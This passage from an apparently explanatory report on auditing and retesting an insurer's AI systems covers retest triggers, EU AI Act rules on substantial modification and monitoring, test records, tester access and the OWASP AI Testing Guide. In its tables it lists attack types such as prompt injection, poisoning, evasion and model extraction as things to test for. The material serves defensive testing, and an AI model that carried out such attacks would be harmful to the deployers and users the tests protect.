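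| Edit to the system prompt | Accuracy on the same files before and after, by language; handovers; prompt injection; prompt leakage | Tests of the photo classifier alone |
| Confidence threshold lowered from 0.85 to 0.80 | Accuracy on photos that no assessor sees, by group; evasion through the whole system; alarm levels of the drift monitor | Prompt leakage; backdoor scans |
| Refresh of the archive index | Review of added and removed documents; search results for fixed claims; accuracy on a sample; injection and poisoning through the archive | Tests of the photo classifier alone |
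| Update to a software library | Outputs on stored inputs, at low and high load. If they differ, also accuracy, speed and fault tests | All other tests, if the outputs match and the library has no security role |
| Drift alarm | Data pipeline; accuracy on newly labelled cases, by group. If the pattern suggests fraud, also evasion and injection | Tests of parts that the shift does not affect |

The last column is a starting point, and an unexpected result should lead to more tests. A newly published attack should also trigger a retest, even if the system hasn't changed. Owotogbe and colleagues also recommend reassessment at planned intervals, and each reassessment should identify which earlier conclusions it affects. Running the full set every year would catch the combined effect of small changes that each seemed harmless.

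### Changes under the AI Act

Some changes to high-risk systems also have legal consequences. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a system counts as new after a "substantial modification" and needs a new conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements). A change made after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system.

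In a new assessment, providers can skip tests on aspects that the change does not affect, according to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which CERRE applies here. They should be able to explain each omission, and a retest table with reasons would help.

It is often unclear whether a change is substantial. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. In a hypothetical case from CERRE, a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants might lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's settings page, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model. Either change could be substantial, depending partly on what the original assessment anticipated. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on this in June 2026.

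Providers can reduce this uncertainty by covering planned changes in the initial assessment. If the insurer's system were high-risk, its assessment could cover monthly archive refreshes that keep accuracy on a fixed set of files within two points of the original figure. A refresh within that limit would probably not be a substantial modification. Covering more kinds of change requires more testing at the start but may avoid new assessments later.

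Whether an update legally counts as a substantial modification is still a poor guide to what needs retesting. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a system that scores patients' surgical risk. Its provider makes an update, planned in advance, that improves accuracy for elderly patients and is probably not a substantial modification. But a second system uses the scores to set alarm levels for patients after surgery, and that system may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

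The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, they must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and, where relevant, examine how it interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, three months before the first high-risk rules apply, so providers will probably have to start their plans without it. Drift monitors, their alarm levels and a retest table could form the core of the plan.

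The chapter on verification and testing in CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard has separate headings for "life cycle triggers", "composite and red-team testing" and "acceptance criteria", which correspond to the retest table, the chained exercise and the pass marks above. The last two sections start on the same page as the next chapter, which leaves little room for detailed pass marks. Providers will probably have to set and justify most of their own.

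### What the test record must contain

A test record should let a competent person who was not involved repeat the test and understand the decision. It needs the following, in addition to the configuration record:

| Part of the record | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Claim and pass mark | The exact claim, the threshold, who set it and when |
| Cases | The files themselves or the rule for drawing them; where the correct answers came from |
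| Procedure | Number of runs, order, time of day, load, random seeds, how the tester reset the system between runs |
| Attacker | Assumed knowledge and access; attempts, hours and money spent; rule for stopping |
| Scoring | Raw outputs, scoring program, instructions for human graders, version of any model used as a judge |
| Results | Every run, including failed and abandoned ones; counts, confidence intervals and results by group |
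| Gaps | What nobody tested, and why |
| Decision | Who accepted the remaining risk, what they fixed, and what will trigger a retest |

Without a record of abandoned runs, a reader cannot tell whether a clean result came from the only run or the best of ten. Readers may also assume that areas the record does not mention are safe. OWASP treats untested areas as findings, and recommends reporting how often an attack worked, because a single pass or fail is weak evidence about a model whose answers vary.

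Working attacks and real claim files are sensitive, so the insurer should keep them in restricted storage and put only their hashes in the main record. If privacy rules require the insurer to delete the claim files, someone can still repeat the test by drawing new files with the same sampling rule.

The insurer can check the record by asking a colleague who did not run the test to repeat the test from it. The classifier should produce almost exactly the same labels on the same photos, software and hardware. Its measured accuracy will vary by chance on a new random sample. If the first test found 92.1% accuracy on 1,000 photos, a second sample of the same size could easily differ by up to 2.4 points, so a result of 90.5% would not contradict the first.

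### Who can run which test

The best tester is often the one with the right access, and no single party has all of it.

| Test | Provider | Deployer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Can test before release, but may lack cases from each customer | Has live cases and eventually their outcomes | Can draw an independent sample if given cases and outcomes |
| Drift | Depends on data from deployers | Sees new inputs every day | Can check the monitor and its records, but is rarely there when drift begins |
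| Faults | Can make any of its own components fail | Can test its own connections and staff | Needs a staging copy |
| Evasion | Has white-box access to its own models | Usually has black-box access | Depends on the agreement |
| Prompt injection | Can test the general product | Can test its own documents, tools and permissions | Needs test accounts and permission |
| Poisoning | Can inspect its own training data | Can inspect its archive, saved notes and feedback | Needs data and records from both |
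| Extraction | Can measure a copy against the original | Needs the provider's permission | Needs the provider's permission |

The insurer has limited access to the rented language model, and an auditor it hired would have no more. To test the model further, the insurer would need the supplier to grant more access or share its own test results.

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish white-box and black-box access from "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documents, data and internal test results. An auditor with the last could discover that someone changed a pass mark after the test, which they could not learn by querying the system. The audit report should state what the auditor could not inspect and how that limits the conclusion.

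An auditor's independence is separate from their access to the system. An internal auditor may know the system better but face pressure to approve it. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend disclosing who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor helped build or run the system.

### The audit-requirements study and the OWASP guide

These recommendations come from an October 2026 study that set out to list what any robustness audit should cover, including robustness to attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues searched 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement, and 41 of the 43 requirements met the study's standard for strong support.

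Comments from two practitioners led to a 44th requirement, on outside dependencies. Auditors should identify the models, data, software and services that other organisations supply, assess how a failure or change in them could affect the system, and state how limited access restricts the conclusion. The researchers added this requirement after the survey, so nobody has rated it. It is still one of the most relevant to the insurer, because the insurer's assistant depends on a model that the insurer cannot inspect.

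The study's main limit is that nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits. The ratings show what practitioners find sensible, and practitioners can easily agree that an audit should check data quality. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only 143 of the 1,720 people invited through GitHub and LinkedIn responded. A stronger test would be to hide known faults in several systems and compare how many faults auditors find with and without the requirements.

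OWASP's AI Testing Guide is more practical. It contains 32 named tests: 14 for applications, seven for models, six for infrastructure and five for data. OWASP classes it as an incubator project, meaning it is still at an early stage. Its test titles cover some of the insurer's needs better than others.

| Insurer's test | Closest titles in the guide |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hallucinations; content bias |
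| Drift | Robustness to new data |
| Faults | Resource exhaustion |
| Evasion | Evasion attacks |
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; agentic behaviour limits; plugin boundary violations |
| Poisoning | Poisoned training sets; fine-tuning poisoning; runtime model poisoning; supply-chain tampering |
| Extraction and confidentiality | Model extraction; prompt disclosure; membership inference; inversion attacks |

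The guide is a good way to check for forgotten attacks. It also includes subjects the insurer might not think of, such as over-reliance on AI, which matters wherever handlers approve the assistant's proposals. But its titles don't include a declared accuracy figure, a silent change in a hosted model or a chain of weaknesses. The insurer would have to add those tests itself and set pass marks based on its own claims and costs.
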